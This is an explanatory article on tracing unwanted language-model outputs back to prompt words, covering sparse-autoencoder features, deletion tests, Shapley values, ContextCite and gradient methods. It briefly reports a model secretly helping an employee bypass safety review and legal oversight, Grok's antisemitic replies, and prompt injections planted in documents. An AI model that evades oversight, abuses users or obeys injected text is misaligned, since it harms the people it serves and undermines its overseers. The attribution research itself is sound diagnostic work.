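# Using a model's internal features to find which words in a prompt caused unwanted behaviour

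## Finding the words in a prompt that led to an unwanted output

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt, which usually contains more than the user's question. The company that deploys the model puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question, and users generally don't see them. When the output is bad, somebody has to work out which words in the prompt caused it. The oldest method is to change some words and try again. A newer proposal is to find the model's internal features (roughly, the concepts) behind the bad output, and then see which words those features correspond to.

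Take an online shop for bicycle parts whose support assistant runs on such a model. Its developer has written this system prompt:

> You are the support assistant of an online shop for bicycle parts. Be blunt and do not pad your answers. Many customers lie about damage to get refunds, so stay on your guard. Never insult a customer. Prices are in euros and include tax.

A customer asks which inner tube fits a 28-inch wheel. The assistant replies that the size is on the side of the tyre, and that the customer could try reading it before wasting everyone's time. The developer wants to know which sentence in the prompt to change. The demand for bluntness seems the most likely cause, but the line about lying customers is almost as likely, and it may take both to produce the rudeness. The model might also reply this way occasionally whatever the shop writes in the prompt.

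It is risky to guess which words in a prompt caused an output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in model transcripts and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, similar to the bicycle shop, a model secretly helped an employee get round safety review and legal oversight. The investigators attributed this to a system-prompt instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a light-hearted comedy turned into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" it stayed a comedy, and few readers would have picked out "hooked" beforehand. A third model, converting code to the programming language MATLAB, threw away the user's data and plotted a sine wave instead. It did the same on other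 MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. The fault is in how the model behaves with MATLAB, because if any word in the prompt is the cause, it is the name of the language, which the user can hardly change.

### How information moves from one word to another

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For each token it computes a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

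*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the account of transformers that much of this research relies on. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for that token alone. Each layer adds its results to this total. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

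Some parts of a layer work on each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads working side by side, and for the token at position $i$ a head computes

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector that the head extracts from the activation at position $j$, and the weight $A_{i,j}$ determines how much of it moves to position $i$. The weights for each $i$ are positive and add up to one. The head then transforms $r_i$ and adds the result to the running total at $i$. Since $j$ never exceeds $i$, information travels only forward, so the system prompt can affect the activations on the customer's question but not the reverse.

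So an activation in the middle of the model carries information about earlier tokens as well as its own. The activation on "tube" may carry information about the demand for bluntness several sentences earlier. This is much of the reason it is hard to find which words caused an unwanted output.

### Features and the sparse autoencoder

A developer can't learn much by looking at the thousands of raw numbers in an activation. Researchers usually assume that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, which means that a particular pattern across the numbers stands for a particular concept and that the model can add several patterns together. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and a direction of this kind is called a feature. Models also seem to hold more features than an activation has numbers, by using directions that are almost at right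 angles to each other. This makes it hard to read the features directly from the activation, so researchers train a second, much simpler network to find them.

This second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. An SAE rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

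$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{m} + s_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + s_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F \mathbf{d}_F$$

with

$$s_k = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_k \cdot \mathbf{x} + t_k)$$

In the first line, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $s_k$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and $\mathbf{m}$ is a constant offset. To calculate $s_k$ in the second line, the SAE compares the activation with a learned detector $\mathbf{e}_k$, adds a learned offset $t_k$, and sets any negative result to zero. The feature is off when $s_k$ is zero and active otherwise.

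Training adjusts all of these quantities to make $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ resemble $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping the strengths small through a penalty on each active feature. The penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the length of its direction, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. This penalty makes the sum sparse. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

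A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation into a list of features short enough to read. The list might include, for example, a feature that Templeton and colleagues found to be strongest on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weaker on other San Francisco landmarks. The features come without labels. A researcher or another language model labels each one by looking at the texts on which it is strongest, so the label is a guess. The list can also be incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may leave out up to 35% of it, and the concept a developer needs may have no feature of its own.

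In the bicycle shop example, we hope that the dictionary contains a feature we would label "contempt" or "hostility", and that this feature was active while the model processed the prompt.

### What it means for words to cause an output

"Which sentence caused this?" needs a definition before any method can answer it. The usual one is counterfactual: the words caused the output to the extent that the output would have been less likely without them. Write $B$ for the target behaviour (here, a hostile reply), $w$ for the words under suspicion, $c$ for the rest of the prompt, and $b$ for a baseline, meaning whatever stands in the place of $w$ once it is gone. Then

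$$\text{effect of } w = P(B \mid c, w) - P(B \mid c, b)$$

The idea is much older than language models. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods for explaining machine-learning models all simulate removing part of the input. It connects this to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. The 26 methods differ in how they remove the part, which behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results as one score per part. The choice of summary matters when words act in combination, as bluntness and suspicion may do in the shop's prompt.

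Suppose the developer runs the original prompt 30 times and gets 12 hostile replies, then deletes the demand for bluntness and gets 3 in another 30 runs. (These numbers are invented.) The effect is 12/30 − 3/30, or 30 percentage points. If she instead replaces the sentence with "Be warm and patient", she may get no hostile replies, an effect of 40 points. If she replaces it with "Keep your answers short", she may still get 9, an effect of only 10 points, which suggests that most of the hostility came from asking for short answers rather than blunt ones. All three figures are correct, but each compares the original prompt with a different alternative.

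Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar real case. They asked Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the parameters were renamed to `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Compared with that baseline, the names "max" and "min" raise the error rate by 83 percentage points. But "upper" and "lower" also trigger the error, so compared with them, "max" and "min" would seem to have very little effect, even though only the baseline has changed.

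Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove part of an input while respecting the rules of probability is to average over many replacements, drawn according to how likely they are given the rest of the input. For a system prompt, this would mean averaging over all the sentences a developer might plausibly have written in that spot, but somebody has to supply those sentences. A developer who already has a new wording in mind is probably better off using it as the baseline, because she wants to know what difference that wording makes.

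The figure also depends on how she grades the replies. "Does the reply insult the customer?" and "Is the reply less friendly than a good shop assistant would be?" will give different rates from the same 30 replies, and possibly point to different words in the prompt. It helps to ask the same question about every reply, before and after the edit. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of this in which one model writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and a second model applies it to ten responses per prompt. A stricter alternative is to measure the probability of the exact reply that the customer received. This takes less compute because it needs no sampling, but a prompt that makes one insult less likely may produce others instead.

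Chance also affects the reply, because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. In this example, the same prompt gave 18 good replies and 12 bad ones. The prompt explains why the probability of a bad reply was 40%, but not why this particular customer got one. The same randomness makes the measurement less precise. With 30 runs on each side, a fall from 40% to 10% has a standard error of about 10 points. With ten runs, the standard error is about 18 points, and a real fall of 30 points could easily look like 12 or 48. Behaviour that appears once in a thousand replies will most likely not appear in 30 runs at all, which is one reason to want a method that does not rely on counting replies.

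Researchers building a dataset can exclude doubtful cases, but someone debugging a live product has to deal with them. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less, so the shop's 30-point change would have counted as neither. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours that shift with any rewording for no apparent reason, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna.

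### The proposal, and three questions inside it

The proposed method is to choose a target behaviour, stated precisely enough to grade, then find the features behind it, and then find which tokens in the prompt activate them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Its authors hoped that better ways of tracing outputs back to inputs could help red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to expose its faults, find the key parts of an input responsible for bad behaviour. They thought some of this was already possible with features alone.

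Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) carried out the first two steps at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then begun to misbehave much more widely. From prompts that sometimes led to a bad reply and sometimes to a good one, they collected 35 pairs of replies, one pair per prompt. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely the bad reply would become, relative to the good one, if the feature were set to a baseline, its average value over a large set of other prompts. They kept the top 100 features and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, and had another model grade the results. Steering with many of the 100 features changed the model's behaviour.

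They did not take the third step. Their method scores every feature on every token, then averages those scores over the whole prompt, so the result identifies a concept but no specific words. The averaging would be easy to leave out, but they used it to reduce the noise that comes with particular tokens and prompts, and scores for single words would include that noise again.

"Locating" a feature can mean finding where it is active or finding what made it active there. People often treat these two questions, and the question of which concept was active, as if one readout answered all three.

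An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a concept can be most active on a different token from the one that triggered it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words from stories the model had written, without using an SAE. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The two versions of the prompt differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. On the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" direction is more active in the 8,000 mg version, and the gap is largest on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Because only the digit changed, the comparison identifies it as the cause. Activations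 from the 8,000 mg prompt alone would have drawn attention to the marker instead.

Across eight other prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion strengths on the marker correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply that followed, compared with 0.59 for the last punctuation mark of the user's message. Information from the whole prompt seems to collect at the marker just before the model starts to write.

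Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, had found something similar in models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. The models represented sentiment on emotional words, and also on commas, full stops and names. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%. Removing it only at the commas reduced it by 36%, so the model was using the sentiment information it had stored there. Even so, rewriting the commas would not be a sensible way to fix a review or a system prompt.

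In the bicycle shop's prompt, then, a hostility feature could well be strongest on the full stop after "stay on your guard", or on the marker before the reply, and the developer can't improve the prompt by rewording either one. A feature for insults will very likely be active on "Never insult a customer" because the sentence is about insults, even though that sentence may be the only thing keeping hostile replies down to 40%. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same limit in probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in activations. Probes pick up correlations, so they can suggest where to look for a cause but cannot confirm one.

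Researchers disagree about how much a developer should rely on the model's internals. Some would edit a sentence in the prompt, rerun the model and count how often the unwanted output appears, which requires access only to the model's replies. Others try to reduce the number of runs by scoring each token directly from the attention weights or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers representing a token. A third group uses features to see which concepts were active on each token, then chooses which sentence to test. More ambitious work estimates how much each feature raised the probability of the unwanted output and traces that influence back through the layers to the tokens it came from. Some researchers distrust learned features for any of these purposes because the features in an SAE's dictionary may not match the units the model computes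 with.

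## Changing the prompt and running the model again

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 gave Grok outdated instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline.

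xAI looked for the responsible words by the oldest method. In a statement that Simon Willison (2025) copied onto his software blog, the company wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes some part of a system to see what changes) and had identified three lines. One began "You tell it like it is" and added that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told Grok to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in its reply. The last asked it to reply "just like a human", be engaging and not repeat information from the post. The line about political correctness is an obvious suspect, but the other two are the sort of thing any social media manager might write. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

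xAI did not publish how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, how it graded the replies, or whether it removed the lines one at a time or all together. So we don't know whether any one line was enough or whether all three were needed. Grok's recovery doesn't tell us either, because xAI also rewrote the surrounding system. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, but an ablation can't rule out the model as a cause. It shows that this model behaved worse with these lines, and another model might have stayed polite when given the same lines.

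Even so, the episode shows why many people would start with this method. If a cause is defined counterfactually, removing the words and rerunning the model measures their effect directly, while every other method has to estimate it. This doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations. An edit that works also fixes the problem, and the developer can deploy it the same day.

Researchers who study other kinds of explanation also use the results of edits as ground truth. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks models which part of a prompt most affects their answer, and scores them against the part whose removal changes the answer most often. Asking a model what influenced it is easier than editing the prompt. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), however, a model told to name only what had changed its answer did much worse at this than one that researchers had trained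 on the results of edits.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

The simplest systematic version is called leave-one-out. The developer deletes each sentence in turn, puts it back, and records how much the output's probability falls. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of sentence $s_i$ as

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i)$$

where $R$ is the reply, $C$ is the whole prompt apart from the user's question, and $C \setminus s_i$ is the same text without that sentence. Here $p$ is the probability of the exact reply. The model doesn't have to write anything to produce this number, because a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply gives the probability of every token in it. A prompt of $n$ sentences needs $n+1$ passes.

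A developer who cares about hostility in general, not one particular insult, can measure the rate of hostile replies instead. The bicycle shop's prompt has five sentences, so she needs six versions of it. At 30 replies per version, that is 180 short replies, which a script can collect in minutes.

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) automate this for graded behaviours. Their algorithm replaces one word or sentence with underscores, reruns the model 10 times (100 for rare behaviours), and scores the outputs with a classifier. If no single replacement brings the score below a chosen threshold, the algorithm tries pairs and then larger sets. It reports only sets with no unnecessary members.

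In one study, researchers used news headlines as prompts and looked for the words that made two small open models continue with right-leaning articles, a target they picked arbitrarily. They then checked whether the words also had this effect in other headlines. They took the 100 headlines that contained the most of the top 20 words, from among those they had not yet analysed. OLMo, one of the models, wrote right-leaning articles for 49.8% of these, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms reduced the figure to 31.4%. This is better evidence than xAI offered, because the words predicted the behaviour on new prompts and changing them reduced it.

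### When either sentence is enough

Leave-one-out is known to miss sentences that matter when a prompt contains more than one sentence that can cause the bad behaviour on its own. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. Suppose a prompt has two of these sentences, and the probability of the behaviour is 0.90 with both present, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.05 with neither. Deleting either sentence lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, so each gets a score of 0.02 (a plain difference in probability, without the logarithms). A developer reading these scores would conclude that neither sentence matters, even though deleting both would lower the probability to 0.05.

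Removing one part of a prompt may not change the output if another part can produce the same behaviour. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One retrieved passage gives the date, April 22, 2025, and another contains an attacker's instruction to output that same date. Removing either passage alone leaves the answer unchanged. Goethals and colleagues found something similar in a long story prompt about the right to own dogs. To reduce the average negativity of LLaMA's stories from 0.96 to zero, they had to mask two sentences together, one calling any infringement on dog ownership immoral and the other calling any coercion against a person's dog immoral.

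The standard remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Start with an empty prompt and add the sentences in random order. Each time, record how much the probability of the behaviour rises when sentence $i$ arrives, then average over all possible orders. Wang and colleagues give the formula as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

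where $N$ is the set of all $n$ sentences, $S$ is any group that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the behaviour when the prompt contains only the sentences in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$.

Two sentences can be added in only two orders. Adding the first sentence before the second raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.88, a gain of 0.83. Adding it after the second raises the probability by 0.02. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, $(0.83 + 0.02)/2 = 0.425$, and the second sentence has the same value by symmetry. The two values add up to 0.85, the difference between the probability with both sentences and the probability with neither.

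So the Shapley value gives credit where leave-one-out gives almost none. But it hides the shape of the problem, because quite different prompts can produce the same value:

| How the two sentences act | Both | Either alone | Neither | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.425 | −0.81 |
| Effects add up | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
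| Both are needed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.85 |

A developer who sees 0.425 twice can't tell whether to delete one sentence or both. Deleting one fixes the problem in the bottom row but does almost nothing in the top row. The last column, which distinguishes the two cases, is the probability with both sentences, minus the two probabilities with only one, plus the probability with neither. A negative number means that the sentences can substitute for each other, and a positive number means that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

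Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every possible subset of the prompt. The shop's five sentences have 32 subsets, which takes a manageable 960 replies at 30 per subset. Twenty sentences have more than a million subsets. In practice, people sample random orders, but Wang and colleagues found that few orders gave poor results and many required a lot of computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to discard useless passages, concluded that leave-one-out is a reasonable but less accurate choice when computation is limited.

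Because the model's replies are random, measuring the hostility rate $v(S)$ twice for the same subset, with 30 replies each time, can give two different numbers. The gains along different orders may then no longer add up to the same total, and *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the Shapley value's mathematical guarantees can fail as a result. Its software can store the first result for each subset and reuse it, which makes the sums consistent but doesn't reduce the noise in the stored number.

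### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way to use random subsets. They wrote it for finding which sentences of a supplied document led to a statement, but it applies to a system prompt just as well. It works as follows:

1. Split the text into $d$ sentences. Make a random version by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability, and record the choice as a list $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
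2. Run the model over this shortened text and the original reply, and record $f(v)$, the probability it now gives to that reply.
3. Repeat, usually 32 times or more.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the results from the lists:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-odds on the left-hand side because a linear model can predict values below zero or above one, which are impossible for a probability. They fit the weights with LASSO, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

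The method can need far fewer runs than there are sentences, because most sentences have no effect on any given statement. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In theory, when only $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed is proportional to $k \log d$, which grows very slowly as the text gets longer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They deleted the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. They also checked whether the weights predicted the effect of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning, on two small models and later on a 70-billion-parameter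 one. It also found more influential sentences than a standard Shapley estimator did with the same number of runs, especially when that number was small.

The test closest to our subject used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. According to the paper, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, but the detailed results vary. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks made by an optimisation program. On Llama-3-8B, it did so for 90 of 91 attacks. In one of the misses, the attack was meant to stop the model from summarising an article about a town in New York State, but ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire in protest against the Vietnam War. This may not have been a mistake, because the model refused to discuss that topic even without the attack.

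ContextCite only partly solves the problem of overdetermined causes. If we fit its linear model to all four versions of the two-sentence example, without the LASSO penalty, both sentences get the same large positive weight, so the developer would at least notice them. But the model predicts a probability of 0.69 with one sentence present, when the true value is 0.88, and 0.15 with neither, when the true value is 0.05. A sum of separate effects can't represent "either is enough". Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this sort of problem when many sentences carry the same information. They suggest leaving a few random deletions out of the fit and checking the model's predictions against them, which takes little extra computation and would reveal the misfit here.

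On a reading test, weights for single words predicted the effects of deletion less well than weights for whole sentences did. This may be because a statement depends on more words than it does sentences, and because words depend strongly on each other. A developer would probably do best to find the sentence first, then try different words in it by hand.

### Faster methods, and methods that find combinations

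Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. A deletion can't affect the results for the text before it, so storing those results saves about half of the computation without loss of accuracy. Two approximations save more. The first deletes whole paragraphs, then examines single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. The second uses a small model from the same family to score the large model's reply. Using the small model worked well for questions about documents, where large and small models presumably need the same facts. It seems riskier for unwanted behaviour, because the small model may not share the fault.

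Wang and colleagues use a similar search to calculate Shapley values faster. They divide the text into groups, keep the groups with the highest scores, split those in half and repeat until single passages remain. They also average only the largest gains, for example the top fifth, reasoning that a passage's effect doesn't show in most orders. This would score each sentence in the two-sentence example at 0.83 rather than 0.425. On one set of questions, the method found 89% of the false passages that attackers had planted in a database.

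The newest result, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), is for very long prompts. It gives an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out value with a number of model evaluations that depends on the desired accuracy but not on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of evaluations. The algorithm fades many tokens by small amounts at once, measures how the output responds, and uses this to estimate the effect of removing each token completely. The accuracy guarantee requires the output to respond smoothly enough, an assumption the paper calls stability, and the paper tests the algorithm only on a model with one billion parameters. The algorithm also needs gradients, so someone who can only send prompts to a model can't use it. Because it estimates leave-one-out values, it would give 0.02 for each sentence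 in our example even if its estimates were exact.

To find combinations, a developer needs a method that estimates the values in the table's interaction column. *SPEX* (2025) does this for texts with about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It needs only the model's outputs, and the paper applies it to a closed model, GPT-4o mini. For 100 words and combinations of up to five, it takes about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that when several words matter in combination, smaller groups of the same words usually matter too. It fits decision trees, which pick up such nested patterns easily, to the results of random deletions, then reads the important combinations off the trees. This took about a tenth as many runs as SPEX and predicted the model's outputs roughly 15 to 25% better than a linear fit of the kind ContextCite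 uses. If bluntness and suspicion are hostile only together, a method like this would find that.

Some causes also act through text the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so deleting the birth date from the source while keeping that sentence doesn't change the age, and the test misses the source's influence. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each statement in a conversation with an AI agent to the earlier step it depends on, then traces that step in turn. With ContextCite as the scorer, each step back takes 64 passes over the conversation. Other investigators rerun the agent from an edited transcript.

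### Rare behaviour and the number of runs

Rerunning the model takes little computation when the prompt is short and the behaviour appears in 40% of replies. It takes much more when the behaviour is rare. If the shop's assistant insults one customer in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 replies without an insult before she can be 95% confident that an edit has pushed the rate below one in a thousand. Distinguishing a rate of one in a thousand from half that rate takes about 47,000 replies to each version of the prompt, and she may have dozens of versions to try.

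Chance variation between batches was a mild problem in Goethals and colleagues' work on toxic text. For one prompt, 6 of OLMo's 100 outputs were toxic, and they counted a mask as an explanation if it brought the number below 5. If the prompt's true rate is 6%, about 28% of batches will contain fewer than 5 toxic outputs without any edit. The masks they reported for this prompt reduced the count to 0 or 1, which is much less likely to happen by chance, but a mask that only just passed the threshold would be very weak evidence that the masked words caused the toxicity.

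The usual alternative to counting replies is to take one insulting reply from the logs and measure how each edit to the prompt changes the probability of that exact text. This takes one pass per edit, however rare the reply is. ContextCite uses this method. One risk is that an edit may make the logged reply less likely while other insults take its place. The developer also needs a model that reports the probability of text she supplies, which not every provider offers.

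### Edits that change more than they should

Any change to a prompt can change the output, even one that keeps the meaning the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence without changing its meaning, the answer changed in 14.1%. They could not distinguish the difference between these rates from chance, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias. When they applied the same control to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. A clear gender bias did remain in a task where a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies.

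Goethals and colleagues' results illustrate the danger. Their story prompts produced an average negativity of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences their method had identified reduced it to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which sentences were paraphrased. The bicycle shop's developer should therefore also reword the line about prices, changing about as many words, and see whether the hostility falls then too. This roughly doubles the number of runs, but it is probably the most useful check she can add.

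A deeper problem is that removing part of a prompt leaves one unlike anything the model normally sees. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* gives an example in which the prompt contains a puzzle about how long some workers need, a requirement that in effect asks for the answer in hours rather than minutes, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the true one. The model usually answers 1. Without the requirement about units, it answers 60 or 30, so the answer changes every time. Without the puzzle's numbers, the model has nothing to calculate, yet it still answers 1 in four runs out of five, apparently because it falls back on small round numbers. Judged by how often removing them changes the answer, the numbers matter much less than the units, which is implausible for an arithmetic problem.

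Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. The best way to handle these cases is to replace the text with plausible new wording instead of deleting it, but methods that rely on hundreds of random deletions can't easily do that.

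### Knowing which words matter without knowing why

Butler and colleagues say their method answers "what combinations of inputs matter?", and they leave how the model computes its answer to other research. Advocates of editing can reply that a developer rarely needs to know this. If removing the demand for bluntness stops the insults, and the control edit doesn't, she can fix the prompt without investigating further. To find out how far the result extends, she can test more prompts, as Goethals and colleagues did with their headlines.

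That reply is reasonable for repairing a prompt, but weaker for diagnosing the cause. xAI reported that three lines in its prompt led Grok to set aside its "core values" to be engaging. Removing the lines can show that they mattered, but the result would be the same if Grok had been imitating the posts around it, without its values playing any part. The two explanations suggest different precautions for the next prompt. More edits could distinguish them, for example by keeping the request to be engaging and removing the instruction about tone, but somebody first has to think of both explanations. A researcher can mechanically test deletions of the words already in a prompt, but this doesn't help them choose replacements or guess which other prompts will cause the same behaviour.

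## Scoring words with gradients and attention

Testing each word of a 400-word prompt by deletion takes 401 passes through the model. Gradient methods score every word with one forward pass and one backward pass. Training uses the same backward pass to calculate how each number inside a model affects its output, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Developers usually view the scores as a heat map, with the highest-scoring words in the darkest colour.

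These methods need an output that the model itself computes, so the bicycle shop's developer can't apply them to the rate of hostile replies. She would instead score each word of the prompt by its effect on the log-probability of one insulting reply from her logs.

### Gradient times input

Each token enters the model as an embedding, the numerical code with which its running total starts. Write $\mathbf{e}_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $S$ for the output. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} S$ lists how fast $S$ changes as each number in the embedding changes. The simplest useful score, which *ABLE* (2026) uses to compare language models with each other, is

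$$\alpha_t = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} S$$

This estimates how much $S$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming $S$ kept changing at its current rate. Researchers call the same first-order estimate attribution patching when they apply it to a model's internals, including its features (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026).

The assumption of a constant rate can fail badly. Suppose the output is a probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = 6$ and one word contributes all of it. The probability is 0.998 with the word and 0.5 without it, so removing the word lowers it by about 0.50. But the slope of $\sigma$ at 6 is only 0.0025, so gradient times input gives $6 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.015$, about a thirtieth of the true effect. The estimate is too small because of saturation, which means that the word has pushed the probability so close to 1 that small changes to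 the word barely affect it.

In this example the developer could avoid the problem by scoring $z$, whose slope is 1 everywhere. This is one reason to score logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. But the same flattening also happens inside the model, where choosing a different output to score doesn't help. For instance, an attention head that already gives one token 99% of its weight barely changes its weights when that token matches slightly better or worse.

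### Integrated gradients

The standard remedy comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It measures the slope at many points between a baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$, then averages:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in the input, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. In the saturation example, with zero as the baseline, the slopes at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way to 6, each multiplied by 6, are 1.37, 0.73, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.03. Their average is 0.50, which matches the true effect, given by the exact integral $\sigma(6) - \sigma(0) \approx 0.498$, to two decimal places.

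In general, the scores for all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Integrated gradients requires more computation, however. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. For the shop's five sentences, deletion takes less computation because it needs only six forward passes to score one logged reply. Integrated gradients takes less when the prompt is long or the developer wants a score for every word.

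Completeness also doesn't settle how to divide the total between words that act together. Like the Shapley value, integrated gradients can give two sentences the same scores whether either one is enough to cause the behaviour or both are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs. They justified it with a set of axioms, including that two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same scores, and claimed that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy them all. Others found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

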